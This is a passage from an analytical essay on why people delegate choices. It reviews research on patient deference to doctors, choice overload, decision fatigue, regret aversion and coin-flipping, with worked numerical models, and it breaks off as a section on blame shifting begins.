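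In most of Kassirer and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined choosing between two medical procedures, neither clearly better. The doctor explained the risks of both, then either told the patient that the choice was hers, which the researchers call autonomy, or recommended one, which they call paternalism. This paternalism was mild, since the patient could ignore the recommendation. In one experiment with 196 people, those who got a recommendation rated the doctor as more competent (5.08 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to return to her and recommend her to others (4.33 against 3.76). They did not rate her as less ethical. In another experiment, participants read about both kinds of doctor side by side, and 67.5% chose the one who gave a recommendation.

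Kassirer and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the preference. One was annoyance at a doctor who refused to answer a question, but the preference persisted when the patient had not asked what to do. The other was that the doctor didn't seem to be making an effort. So in another experiment the adviser went through similar past cases with the participant before either making a recommendation or helping her reach her own decision. This raised the ratings of both kinds of adviser and roughly halved the gap in perceived helpfulness, but did not close it. The preference also appeared when the advice was about choosing a retirement plan. Kassirer and colleagues think patients take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that the doctor either doesn't know or is unwilling to help.

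Doctors do not seem to expect this. When 127 physicians read a nearly identical scenario, they split about evenly on whether withholding their opinion would make them look more or less competent and helpful.

In the last experiment, 805 participants made a real choice between two raffles after hearing from a supposed expert. The expert told some to choose whichever raffle they were more comfortable with, and gave others the same advice plus a recommendation. Participants also rated how difficult the choice was and decided how much to pay the expert, up to 10 cents. On average, the recommendation made no difference to the payment. But participants who found the choice hard preferred the expert who gave a recommendation, while those who found it easy were indifferent or preferred the expert who left the choice to them. Kassirer and colleagues estimated that someone who rated the difficulty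 two points above average would pay the recommending expert about half a cent more, and someone two points below average would pay him about 0.7 cents less.

These effects are small, and participants reported the difficulty themselves instead of being assigned a hard or an easy choice, so people who find choices hard may want different things from an adviser than other people do. The experiments are still useful evidence about what patients mean when they ask a doctor to decide. Participants valued an expert's opinion but kept the final decision, and a patient who gets a clear opinion may have little further need to delegate.

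### Knowledge, strain or habit

The best evidence on whether patients want a larger role once they know more comes from trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and their benefits and harms. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled these trials and found that patients who used the aids were less likely to take a passive role than patients who received usual care. However, the trials mostly recorded the role patients took rather than the role they wanted.

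Patients' own reports fit with this. Sherlock et al. (2019) cite a systematic review that found that many patients feel unable, rather than unwilling, to take part in decisions. These patients underrate their ability to understand the information. Some also fear being left to decide alone, so they ask what the doctor recommends, which the doctor can easily take as a refusal to be involved. HEXI's *Shared decision making*, a University of Oxford web page on patients' experiences, gives similar reasons. Some patients deliberately choose to trust a professional, while others feel unqualified, or not ready until they have learned more or gained experience of their illness. Even people used to making choices about their health sometimes back away from deciding when they develop a new condition.

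The study of older adults with several chronic conditions found no sign that training doctors or patients to share decisions has the same effect as information. Patients in the shared decision-making programme wanted much the same role as those who received usual care, and they were no more likely to get the role they wanted (49% against 58%, a difference that could be due to chance). Few patients in either group wanted the doctor to decide in the first place, so there was little room for change.

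The emotional strain of deciding is harder to isolate. Kassirer and colleagues' raffle experiment shows that people value a recommendation more when they feel torn, but feeling torn between raffles is not much like fearing death. If strain were a major motive, the sickest patients should be the most eager to defer. Arora and McHorney's results fit that prediction, but the Chicago results contradict it. Severe illness also tends to make medical questions more complicated, so even a consistent link between illness and deference would not show whether patients were avoiding distress or relying on expertise. Strain is probably a stronger motive in end-of-life decisions, especially for parents deciding for a child.

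Habit and status are the most plausible explanation for the differences between groups. In *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, researchers interviewed 34 older patients in German general practices about imaginary medical decisions. Most assumed that the doctor would decide. One 73-year-old woman said, "if the decisions are important, then he makes them alone anyway." She was describing how she thought medicine works, and she may never have considered whether she would like it to work differently. Sherlock et al. add that some patients, even well-informed ones, keep their preferences to themselves for fear that staff will think them difficult. This assumption and this fear would help explain why older and less educated people defer more often, and why deference seems to have declined since the 1980s. The decline is harder to explain by the gap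 in knowledge between doctors and patients, which has surely not closed, although the internet has made it easier for patients to narrow it.

Patients seem to want the doctor to decide mainly because the doctor knows more and they doubt their own knowledge. Habit probably explains much of the rest among older patients, and strain matters most when the choice is close or frightening. If so, their answers mostly reflect V(delegate) in the earlier inequality and are weak evidence about the intrinsic value of control. Nearly all patients want to be offered choices and asked for their opinion, which suggests that few of those who want the doctor to decide are indifferent to having a say.

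## Too many options and the effort of choosing

Patients usually have to choose between a few treatments that are hard to understand, while shoppers and savers often face dozens of options that are each fairly simple but take a long time to compare. Psychologists speak of choice overload when adding options makes people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they choose. If choice overload is common, many people have a reason to let someone else decide that doesn't depend on how much the delegate knows. In the earlier inequality, a long list of options raises c, the decision cost.

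Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) point out in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* that most models of choice in economics and psychology imply that a larger set of options can't leave the chooser worse off. For example, a shopper who likes one of six jams can buy the same jam when the shop stocks 24, and ignore the 18 extra jams.

### When extra options cost more than they are worth

The usual answer is that the shopper doesn't know which jam she likes best until she has looked at them, and looking takes effort. Suppose that the value of each jam to her is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she inspects n jams and takes the best, she gets n/(n+1) on average, which is 0.86 for 6 jams and 0.96 for 24. Suppose also that each inspection costs her 0.02 in time and bother. Her net value is then

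n/(n+1) − 0.02n

The first term rises quickly and then barely at all, while the effort of choosing rises by the same amount with every jam. The net value peaks at 6 jams. With 24, she is no better off than if the shop had stocked only one.

| Jams on offer | Best jam, on average | Cost of inspecting all | Net value | Net value if she can stop early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
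| 6 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

In the last column, shoppers can stop looking, which this simple model leaves out. If the best jam so far is worth r, the next one will beat it with probability 1 − r, and by (1 − r)/2 on average when it does. Another inspection is therefore worth (1 − r)²/2, which is less than the 0.02 deducted for each inspection once r exceeds 0.8. A shopper who stops at the first jam worth 0.8 or more will look at about five of the 24 on average, and she does slightly better with the long menu than with the short one.

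So the effort of looking can't produce choice overload by itself. Something must also keep people from stopping at a sensible point, or make long menus worse in some other way. Scheibehenne and colleagues list several candidates. The best options in a large set tend to be more alike, which makes it harder to compare them and to justify picking one. The runner-up is also likely to be better, so there is more to regret. And a large selection may raise people's hopes of finding something perfect. Shoppers may also be unable to use the stopping rule above, which works only if they know what a jam worth 0.8 tastes like. Someone new to exotic jams can't tell whether the one in front of her is unusually good, so she may feel she has to try them all or give up.

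### Jams, chocolates and pension funds

The best-known evidence comes from a tasting booth in Draeger's, an upmarket California grocery that stocked over 300 kinds of jam. In a paper published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper described setting out either 6 or 24 exotic jams from one brand and giving everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any of the brand's jams. Of the shoppers who passed the larger display, 60% stopped, compared with 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Overall, about 2 in every 100 passers-by bought a jam when 24 were on display, compared with 12 in every 100 when there were 6.

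The larger display may have drawn in more idle browsers, but this can't explain much of the gap in purchases. If the extra 20 people who stopped out of every hundred had all bought nothing, and the other 40 had behaved like those at the small display, 12 of the 60 would still have bought a jam, which is 20%. More awkwardly, the coupon covered the whole brand, so both groups could choose from the same shelf, and Iyengar and Lepper varied only how many jams people saw at the booth.

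They also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose a Godiva chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They then rated their chosen chocolate lower (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale), and 12% accepted a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6.

Iyengar then looked for the same effect in a decision with much more at stake: whether to save in a 401(k), an American workplace pension in which employees choose how much of their pay to save and which funds to put it in. *How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003) used the 2001 records of 793,794 employees in 647 plans run by the investment company Vanguard. The plans offered between 2 and 59 funds. For every ten extra funds, the share of employees who saved anything was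 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that 75% would take part in a plan with two funds and about 60% in a plan with 59.

The fall is modest, but in the same analysis ten extra funds roughly cancelled out the 1.8-point rise in participation that went with a ten-percentage-point increase in the employer's match rate. The analysis adjusted for pay, age, sex, years in the job, the wealth of the employee's neighbourhood and several features of the plan. But nobody assigned the menus at random, and firms that offer many funds may differ from others in ways the records don't capture. For example, a firm might add funds to please a few keen investors while most of its staff have no interest in the plan. Later research on similar plans had mixed results. BenefitsPRO's *How many investment options should you give retirement savers in 401(k)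 plans?* (2019) describes work by the investment research firm Morningstar in which longer menus had a positive effect on some savers.

### A real effect, or an average of nothing?

Scheibehenne and colleagues collected every experiment they could find, published or unpublished, in which researchers varied the number of options. They found 50 experiments, with 63 comparisons and 5,036 participants. They expressed each result in standard deviations, with positive numbers for choice overload and negative numbers for a benefit from more options. The result was 0.77 for the jam study and 0.88 for the chocolate study. The average across all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

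Direct attempts to repeat the experiments had also failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam study again in an upmarket German supermarket, with 504 people instead of the original 249, and found no sign of overload. Greifeneder found none with exotic chocolates. Evidence from ordinary shops was also weak. When retailers cut the number of products, sales sometimes rose, but often they fell or did not change.

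Results varied widely around this average, however, and chance would not explain about 68% of the variation between experiments. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six largest and six smallest effects, the average stayed at zero and this share dropped to 22%, so most of the disagreement came from a few experiments with large effects in opposite directions. The clearest pattern was that people who already knew what they liked did better with more options. Published experiments also showed more overload than unpublished ones, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and newer experiments showed less than older ones. Journals may have been more willing to publish a surprising result when it was new.

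Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected that an average of this kind is uninformative because it mixes situations where overload should occur with situations where it shouldn't. In one of Chernev's own experiments, people choosing from 16 chocolates instead of 4 showed overload (0.72) if they had no ideal chocolate in mind, and the opposite (−0.36) if they did. Averaging the two makes it look as if the size of the selection hardly matters.

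This is a good argument, but it explains less than it seems to. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd's 2011 *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* pointed out that participants had no strong prior preferences in 58 of the 63 comparisons. Leaving out everyone with prior preferences or under time pressure gave an average effect size of only 0.04. When they also left out their own experiments, in case these were biased against the effect, the average rose to 0.14, which was still not distinguishable from zero. People who don't already know what they like therefore do not reliably experience overload, although knowing seems to protect against it.

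Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, answered with a meta-analysis of their own. It covered 53 experiments, all of them from published articles according to Research Live's *New frontiers*. They identified four conditions that affect whether more options do harm:

- whether the person is trying to choose something or is only browsing
- how unsure she is about what she wants
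- how difficult the task is, for example because time is short
- how complex the set of options is, for example because no option stands out as the best

Once they took these into account, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant. The two reviews do not flatly contradict each other, since an effect can average near zero and still be substantial for a hurried shopper buying something unfamiliar. But the first review found more overload in published work, and leaving out unpublished experiments would tend to make the effect look larger. Scheibehenne and colleagues also warn that the hypothesis could become impossible to test if its supporters keep explaining failures by adding conditions they had not stated in advance.

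Simonsohn and colleagues (2014), in *p-Curve and Effect Size*, took a different approach to selective reporting, using only the statistically significant results in a literature. If there is no true effect, a significant p-value is as likely to be 0.04 as 0.01, but if there is a real one, very small values are more common. The distribution of these values therefore gives an estimate of the true effect without anyone having to track down the experiments that failed. Choice overload was one of the literatures they tested. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, count the result, along with the 2010 review, as evidence against the effect. They count the 2015 meta-analysis as evidence for it, along with a 2018 one by Blakeley McShane and Böckenholt, which found strong support. Böckenholt worked on both meta-analyses, so they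 are not fully independent.

Zhang and Xu think the conflicting results are a sign that choice overload is real. In their account, satisfaction first rises with the number of options and then falls, because the benefits of variety level off while the drawbacks keep growing. A typical experiment compares one small set with one large one, so it can't show this curve. If satisfaction peaks at a different number of options for different people, some experiments will find overload and others the reverse. Zhang and Xu argue mathematically that the particular pattern of inconsistencies in this literature could arise only if there is such a peak and its position varies.

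The jam arithmetic shows how this could happen. A shopper who knows jam well might need only a quarter of the effort to judge each jar, so that inspecting one lowers her net benefit by 0.005. If she still looks at every jar, her ideal menu has 13 jams instead of 6, and she is slightly better off with 24 than with 6 (0.84 against 0.83). The novice's net benefit falls from 0.74 with 6 jams to 0.48 with 24. An experimenter who compared the two menus would find a large harm, a small benefit or something in between, depending on the mix of experts and novices among the shoppers.

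Choice overload probably does happen, mostly to people who are buying something unfamiliar and have trouble comparing the options, but a long menu is probably not harmful in general. Researchers have sometimes had trouble finding the effect in other settings where they expected it, even in a market as confusing as American prescription drug insurance.

### Too few options

Researchers mostly gave people a small or large set of options and looked for signs of overload. Elena Reutskaja, Nathan Cheek, Iyengar and Barry Schwartz instead asked people how much choice they had in everyday life. They describe the results in a Behavioral Scientist article, *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*. In their 2022 paper, 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States estimated how many options they had when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes,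 jobs, education and doctors, and said how many they would ideally have.

People had fewer options than they wanted 51% of the time, the number they wanted 35% of the time, and more than they wanted 14% of the time. Russians and Indians reported too many options in 6% and 5% of cases. Overload was common in the United States, but mainly for homes and soft drinks. Having too few options was also linked to a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many, and in some domains in China and Japan having too many was not linked to dissatisfaction. Two of the researchers, Iyengar and Schwartz, had done much to make choice overload famous through the jam study and the book *The Paradox of Choice*, respectively, which makes their change of emphasis more persuasive.

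Their survey may underestimate overload, though. It is easy to say you would like more options, and the jam study suggests that people can't always tell when a selection will put them off, since the larger display drew more shoppers. Even so, the answers don't fit well with the idea that most people feel burdened by choice and would be glad to get rid of it.

In the United States, people with too few doctors to choose from could be six times less satisfied than people with too many. Yet many American patients would leave the final decision about treatment to the doctor. These preferences are compatible, because someone who plans to rely heavily on another person's judgment has good reason to want a say in who that person is.

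### Decision fatigue

Some psychologists think the effort of choosing carries over, so that making many decisions leaves people worse at the next task that takes self-control. This idea, called decision fatigue, is based on ego depletion, the broader theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that effort uses up. If that is right, delegating some decisions would leave people less tired when they make the rest.

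The theory has not held up well. Evan Carter and colleagues reanalysed the ego depletion experiments in 2019, correcting for selective publication, and concluded that the true effect was not meaningfully different from zero. *Mindful Meta-Analysis*, a critique on a blog about replication in psychology, disputes this. It uses a different correction, puts the average effect at 0.33 standard deviations and estimates that 63% of the effects are larger than 0.2. The choice between these estimates depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. As with choice overload, the average may be the wrong thing to look at, but someone deciding whether to delegate decisions to save willpower has little solid evidence to go on.

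In some experiments, delegating even seemed to be more tiring than choosing. Usta and Häubl (2010), in *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, had 53 students hold down a keyboard key for as long as they could, before and after a decision about an imaginary holiday. Some chose between two hotels in the Bahamas. The others read the descriptions and then learned that an experienced travel agent had chosen for them. Everyone was told that previous guests had rated their hotel slightly above the other one.

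The students with an agent reported less effort than those who chose for themselves (3.2 against 5.9 out of 10), but afterwards they held the key down for 52 seconds less than before, while the others showed no significant drop. Those with an agent were also less satisfied with the decision (7.0 against 8.5 out of 10), although the outcome was equally good. In a second experiment, 98 people considered an imaginary wrist injury that could be treated with a drug or surgery. Those whose doctor made the decision were more likely to pick chocolate cake over fruit salad afterwards than those who made it themselves, which Usta and Häubl took as a sign of weaker self-control. The difference disappeared among people who had first read sentences affirming free will. Usta and Häubl therefore think handing over a decision threatens people's image of themselves as free agents, and that coping with the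 threat wears them out.

These results are shaky. The samples were small, several of the key differences barely reached statistical significance, and the measures of tiredness depend on the same disputed theory. The experimenters also decided who would delegate, so the delegation wasn't voluntary in the ordinary sense. A student assigned a travel agent she never asked for may resent it, while a family that hires one to plan a complicated trip may be relieved. The experiments do show that doing less work doesn't always make people happier with a decision, so delegating may have effects besides removing c.

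### Wanting a shorter menu

If choice overload is real, someone suffering from it might walk away, take the first acceptable option, or pick whatever is easiest to understand. She might also ask for a shorter list, a recommendation, or for someone else to choose for her. She gives up the decision itself only if she asks someone else to choose.

Most of the shoppers at Draeger's walked away. Nobody at the booth offered to choose a jam for them, so we can't know whether they would have accepted. The employees in the Vanguard records who did not join their plan also didn't hand the decision to anyone, and they lost the tax benefits of saving. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may "surrender the choice to someone else", but their data show only who saved and who didn't.

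In other cases people still made the decision themselves but simplified it. Employee Benefit Adviser's *Study: Too many choices impair 401(k) decisions* describes an experiment in which one group chose from 11 gambles and another from 3. Both sets included a simple, less risky gamble of five dollars, and many more people chose it from the set of 11. In the same research, employees whose plans offered more funds put less of their money into shares. Savers who do this may be choosing less well than they would from a shorter menu.

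Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues propose very different remedies. One is to enrol employees in a standard plan by default. Another is to offer them a menu of ten funds plus an eleventh entry for "many more choices". This spares employees most of the effort but leaves them the decision. It still involves some delegation, because whoever picks the ten funds has already made much of the choice, but an employee who dislikes the ten can look at the rest.

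In the jam example, a shopper who feels she must inspect all 24 jams gets roughly 0.48 on average. If a friend handed her a jar at random, she would get 0.50 with no effort, so delegating would be slightly better even if the friend knew nothing about her tastes. But if the friend took away 18 jars at random and let her choose from the remaining six, she would get 0.74. To do better than the short list, the friend would have to pick jams worth more than 0.74 to her on average, and even more if she enjoys choosing. Her complaint about the long shelf would be the same whether a shorter list or a delegate would serve her better.

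An experiment could separate these wishes by giving people a long menu and letting them pay for a shorter one, a delegate or the chance to leave. Some of the experiments already described come close. Le Lec and Tarroux's subjects valued a menu less than its best item alone, which suggests they would have paid for a shorter menu. Kassirer and colleagues' participants paid slightly more for a recommendation when they found the choice hard, but still made the choice themselves. Both results fit a wish for less work better than they fit a wish for less control.

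## Avoiding regret by letting someone else choose

Some choices take little work and are still unpleasant to make. A person with two similar job offers may have read everything available on both and still dread picking the worse one. If she asks a friend to pick, she saves no effort, but she may blame herself less if the job turns out badly.

Psychologists distinguish disappointment from regret after a bad result. Disappointment is feeling that things turned out worse than one had hoped, whoever caused it. Regret also requires having made the choice oneself. Rain on a holiday is disappointing, and it also causes regret if the traveller turned down somewhere sunnier. Letting someone else choose reduces disappointment only if that person chooses better, but it might reduce regret even if that person chooses at random.

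### Paying not to pick

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, in which people choosing between options also consider how they will feel when they compare the result with what they turned down. Suppose one of two bets will pay 100 and the other nothing, and a person has no idea which. Suppose also that if she picks the loser, her regret will feel as bad as losing 30.

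Choosing a bet: ½ × 100 − ½ × 30 = 35

Being assigned a bet: ½ × 100 = 50

She would pay up to 15 to have someone else pick, so her control premium is −15. If she minded losing equally no matter who picked the bet, she would subtract the 30 in both cases. Both would then be worth 35, and she would pay nothing to have someone else pick.

Loomes and Sugden also included the pleasure of having picked well, which they called rejoicing. If that pleasure were also worth 30, choosing would be worth 50 and she would again pay nothing to avoid it. So people pay to avoid choosing only if they expect regret to outweigh rejoicing.

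Regret also matters more when the choice is close. If she has a probability p of picking the winner, choosing is worth 100p − 30(1 − p), which is less than the 50 she would get from a coin flip whenever p is below about 0.62. Someone should therefore choose for herself when she is fairly sure which bet is better, and let a friend or a coin decide when she can barely tell them apart.

Regret can also make a person want fewer options. Todd Sarver's *Anticipating Regret* (2008) models this. Suppose a woman can have a certain 55, and her regret is 30% of any amount she misses out on. If she is also offered a bet with an even chance of winning 100, she still takes the 55, but half the time she learns that she missed out on 45. Her expected regret is 6.75, so the larger menu is worth only 48.25 to her, and she would pay to remove a bet she would never take. This might be why Le Lec and Tarroux's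 subjects valued a menu less than its best item.

### Delegating difficult choices

*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2018) reports eight experiments on whether people delegate more when a choice is difficult. In most of them, participants faced either an easy or a hard version of a choice and could make it themselves or delegate it. The table shows how many delegated in six of the experiments.

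| Choice | What made it hard | Delegated when easy | Delegated when hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | Two similar pairs instead of two different kinds | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours instead of 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Treatment for a neck injury | Medical jargon instead of plain language | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor | Each doctor better in one important way | 29% | 44% |
| Foreign film to rent | Two films the person liked about equally | 44% | 66% |
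| Ice cream | Two flavours the person liked about equally | 32% | 42% |

The choices about earphones and jelly beans were real, and the others were hypothetical. Participants consistently delegated more when the choice was hard, although the difference for jelly beans could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In most cases, the majority still decided for themselves.

Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate difficult decisions regardless of how important the decision is or how expert the delegate is. They tested importance with a choice of doctor, telling some participants that the choice would bind them for a year and others that they could switch at any time for free. This made no clear difference to how many delegated, but it barely changed how important the choice seemed (4.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). So the experiment can't show whether people would delegate a decision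 that mattered much more to them.

In the film experiment, participants delegated more often to a friend who had seen both films (68%) than to one who had seen neither (42%). But a hard choice raised delegation by about the same amount with either friend, from 57% to 79% with the knowledgeable one and from 30% to 54% with the other. The second increase is better evidence that people delegate to avoid regret, because a friend who has seen neither film can do little except take the decision away.

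The neck injury experiment is harder to interpret. The jargon made the decision feel difficult, but it may also have reminded participants how much more the doctor knew. Participants also seem to have read the jargon less carefully, since 41% of those given it answered three questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 72% of those given the plain version. Among those who answered correctly, the jargon still raised delegation from 14% to 38%, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

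In another experiment, Steffel and Williams asked students to imagine shopping for tea. Unlike shoppers at the Draeger's jam booth, some were offered help with choosing. Without a shop assistant, 64% would buy from a selection of 6 teas and 37% from a selection of 30. When an assistant offered to help, 61% would buy from the small selection and 86% from the large one. The assistant recommended a tea only from those the student had said she was considering, so students who accepted help still made part of the choice. The sample was small, with 132 students across four conditions, but the results suggest that some people who would buy nothing from a large selection would buy something if someone helped them finish choosing.

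### Is it really regret?

People might delegate difficult choices because they hope for a better result, or because thinking is tiring. To test for regret, Steffel and Williams asked 817 people to imagine choosing between two flavours of ice cream, with a server offering to choose for them. Participants rated how much they would prefer to let the server decide, then imagined choosing alone and being unhappy with the flavour. They answered four questions about the regret they would feel, such as how much they would want to kick themselves, and four about disappointment, such as how powerless they would feel to get a good flavour.

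People did not delegate more when both flavours were unappealing, which suggests that disappointment was not their main reason for delegating. Steffel and Williams then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps. They found that a harder choice led people to expect more regret, and that people who expected more regret were keener to delegate. Disappointment affected delegation only by increasing expected regret.

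This is fairly weak evidence that regret is the main motive. The effect through perceived difficulty alone was between 0.18 and 0.41 points on the seven-point delegation scale (95% confidence interval), while the effects through the two paths that included regret were at most 0.04 and 0.03 points. Most of the measured effect therefore did not pass through regret, and fatigue or doubt about one's own judgement could account for it. Participants also answered the questions about regret after saying whether they would delegate, so some may have been justifying that answer. The experimenters varied how hard the choice was, not how much regret people expected, so a trait such as indecisiveness could have increased both regret and delegation. A better test would vary whether people find out how the rejected option turned out.

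### Parents whose babies died

Atul Gawande wanted doctors he had never met to decide how to treat his premature daughter. He wrote that even if he made the right choice, "I could not live with the guilt if something went wrong." Gawande is a surgeon, so a lack of medical knowledge was probably not his main reason.

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to withdraw or limit life support. Nine interviews were with American parents and ten with French parents. In the American hospitals the parents made the decision, and in the French ones the doctors did.

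Several American parents blamed themselves. One mother, Sharon, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and they generally seemed to be coping better. But parents in both countries wanted information and were ambivalent about who should decide. Bridget, an American mother, felt guilty about the decision but was also angry that doctors had not asked her before other procedures. Denise, a French mother, preferred the doctors to decide but thought they shouldn't be the only ones to say when to stop.

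In *Autonomy Gone Awry*, the larger study that the interviews came from, Orfali and Gordon also found that French parents were more satisfied and coped better with the loss. But the comparison between the countries was not randomised. American parents dealt with frequently changing medical teams, and the researchers could not tell whether these parents would have felt better in a better organised hospital that still left the decision to them. French doctors also gave parents less information about alternatives, and French parents may trust doctors more.

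To remove these differences, Botti and colleagues asked American students to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. Continuing treatment meant a 40% chance of death and a 60% chance of survival with severe disability. In the first experiment, some students made the decision, and others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment. Among students whose Julie died, those who had made the decision reported more negative feelings than those who had learned about both options but whose doctors had decided (7.35 against 6.61 on a nine-point scale), even though they were more confident that the decision was right.

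Responsibility does not explain all of the results, however. A third group read that the doctors had decided, but was not told about the option of continuing treatment. These students felt as bad as those who had made the decision themselves (7.53), although they were no more responsible than the other students whose doctors had decided. The researchers' measure also combined guilt with feelings such as being nervous, upset and concerned, so it reflects general distress more than regret.

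In the last experiment, some students read that the doctors thought nothing could be done except withdraw treatment. The table shows the average negative feelings.

| | Parents decide | Doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Doctors say nothing else can be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Botti and colleagues think the doctors' opinion closed the gap by making the parents feel less responsible. That explanation fits the left-hand column, but nearly half of the change came from students in the right-hand column feeling worse, which reduced responsibility can't explain.

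These students did not seem keen to give up the decision. In the first experiment, those who had to decide rated how much they liked deciding at 1.6 out of 9, but they rated how much they would rather the doctors had decided at only 2.7. Those whose doctors decided mostly liked not having to decide, yet they rated how much they would rather have decided themselves at 4.5 to 4.8. Steffel and Williams suggest that people assigned to have someone else choose resent losing their freedom. That resentment could explain the second group's answers but not the first's. A parent may feel a duty to decide that is stronger than the wish to be spared the pain.

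### Leaving it to a coin

A coin has no expertise, so someone who lets it decide can't be hoping for a better-informed choice. This makes coin flips useful for studying regret, although people may also flip a coin to save effort or because they enjoy the gamble.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, looked for this behaviour among applicants to German universities. The central clearinghouse asked each applicant for several ranked lists of universities, any of which could determine where she got a place. An applicant who put Munich above Berlin on one list and Berlin above Munich on another was partly leaving the outcome to chance. In the 2014 working-paper version, Dwenger and colleagues excluded cases with a rational explanation and found that 14% of applicants still submitted contradictory lists. They estimated that at least a fifth of these applicants, or about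 3% of all applicants, got a place at a university they liked less than one they would otherwise have got into.

Not everyone who submits inconsistent lists wants a random result. The German system was complicated, and an earlier study of it, *Telling the Truth May Not Pay Off* (2007), argued that honest lists could be a bad strategy for some applicants. Dwenger and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, but they acknowledge that applicants may have misunderstood the system. Some applicants might also have been trying to avoid disappointment. *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2019) shows that people who hate falling short of their expectations may avoid small chances of a good result. The theory concerns a different admission procedure, but an applicant in Germany might likewise leave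 her dream university off a list to avoid getting her hopes up.

Dwenger and colleagues therefore ran simpler experiments with gift vouchers. In one, 69 students chose twice between the same two prizes, knowing that their first choice had a 60% chance of counting and their second a 40% chance. Anyone with a clear favourite should have picked it both times, but 28% picked different prizes. In a group that chose only once, 81% picked the more popular prize, while 64% of those who chose twice picked it in their second choice. In another experiment, 53% of students picked an explicit lottery between two vouchers when they could have had either one for certain.

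The researchers attribute this to responsibility aversion, the wish to avoid an action that may turn out to be wrong. Someone who flips a coin and gets the worse prize can blame the coin. But the researchers deliberately used prizes of similar value, so students lost little by leaving the choice to chance, and some may have liked the gamble. The survey of applicants in the 2018 article indicates that people chose random allocations on purpose, but not whether they did so to avoid regret. The best evidence that some people actively want a coin flip is an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, cited by Dwenger and colleagues, in which a significant fraction of participants were willing to pay for one.

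These experiments also can't show how many people like responsibility. Dwenger and colleagues call people "responsibility loving" if they enjoy making a daring choice that might turn out to be wrong. Such people never flip the coin, so their behavior looks the same as that of people who don't care about responsibility.

The economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't make up their minds to flip a virtual coin on his website. According to *Randomised experiment*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 22,500 people did. Their decisions ranged from changing their hair colour to getting divorced. Participants could ignore the coin, but *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) found that people facing important decisions were more likely to make a change if the coin told them to. Six months later, those told to make a change were also happier and more satisfied with their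 decision than those told to keep things as they were.

The random coin flip makes the comparison fairer, because people who leave a job may differ in many ways from people who stay. But the happiness ratings are self-reported, and people pleased with a change may have been more willing to answer the follow-up survey. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. Regret could be one reason, since people tend to regret bad results more when they come from acting than from doing nothing. If so, some of Levitt's participants were already avoiding regret by staying put, and the coin helped them act by giving them something else to blame. Levitt did not measure why they flipped it, though.

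### Regretting the delegate

Delegating can also cause regret, because asking someone else to choose is itself a choice. In the example of the two bets, suppose the person would feel regret worth 40 if her friend picked the loser, because she had ignored her own hunch about the other bet. Delegating is then worth 50 − ½ × 40 = 30, less than the 35 she gets from choosing, so she would pay 5 to keep the decision. In this case, the wish to avoid regret produces a positive control premium.

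In Steffel and Williams' pilot study, 196 participants imagined getting an ice cream they disliked. They rated their own responsibility at 5.9 out of 7 if they had chosen it and 4.5 if Jenny had. Even when Jenny had chosen, they rated her responsibility at only 3.3. If regret fell in proportion to responsibility on this scale, the regret cost of 30 would fall only to about 21. Delegating would then be worth about 39 instead of 50, and the person would pay about 4 to avoid choosing instead of 15. The conversion from ratings to money is crude, but it shows that delegating may relieve much less regret than the simple theory implies. Similarly, an investor who hires an adviser may still regret picking that one.

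The wish to avoid regret probably makes people more likely to decide for themselves when they already have a preference, because if the delegate does badly they will know exactly what they would have chosen. It probably makes them more likely to delegate when they have no idea which option is better. How the delegation comes about should matter too. The French parents never had to ask the doctors to decide, so they could not blame themselves for having asked. An American parent who had the right to decide and passed it to the doctors might still have wondered whether she should have kept it. Someone who keeps a veto over the delegate's choice may likewise regret not using it.

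## Shifting responsibility and blame

Blame shifting means delegating a choice in the hope that other people will blame the delegate if it turns out badly. Unlike regret, blame comes from other people, so it requires a victim or at least an onlooker. Someone who books a bad hotel for herself may regret it, but if she books it for her boss, he may blame her. If she delegates the booking, the blame moves to the delegate only if her boss accepts that the delegate is at fault.

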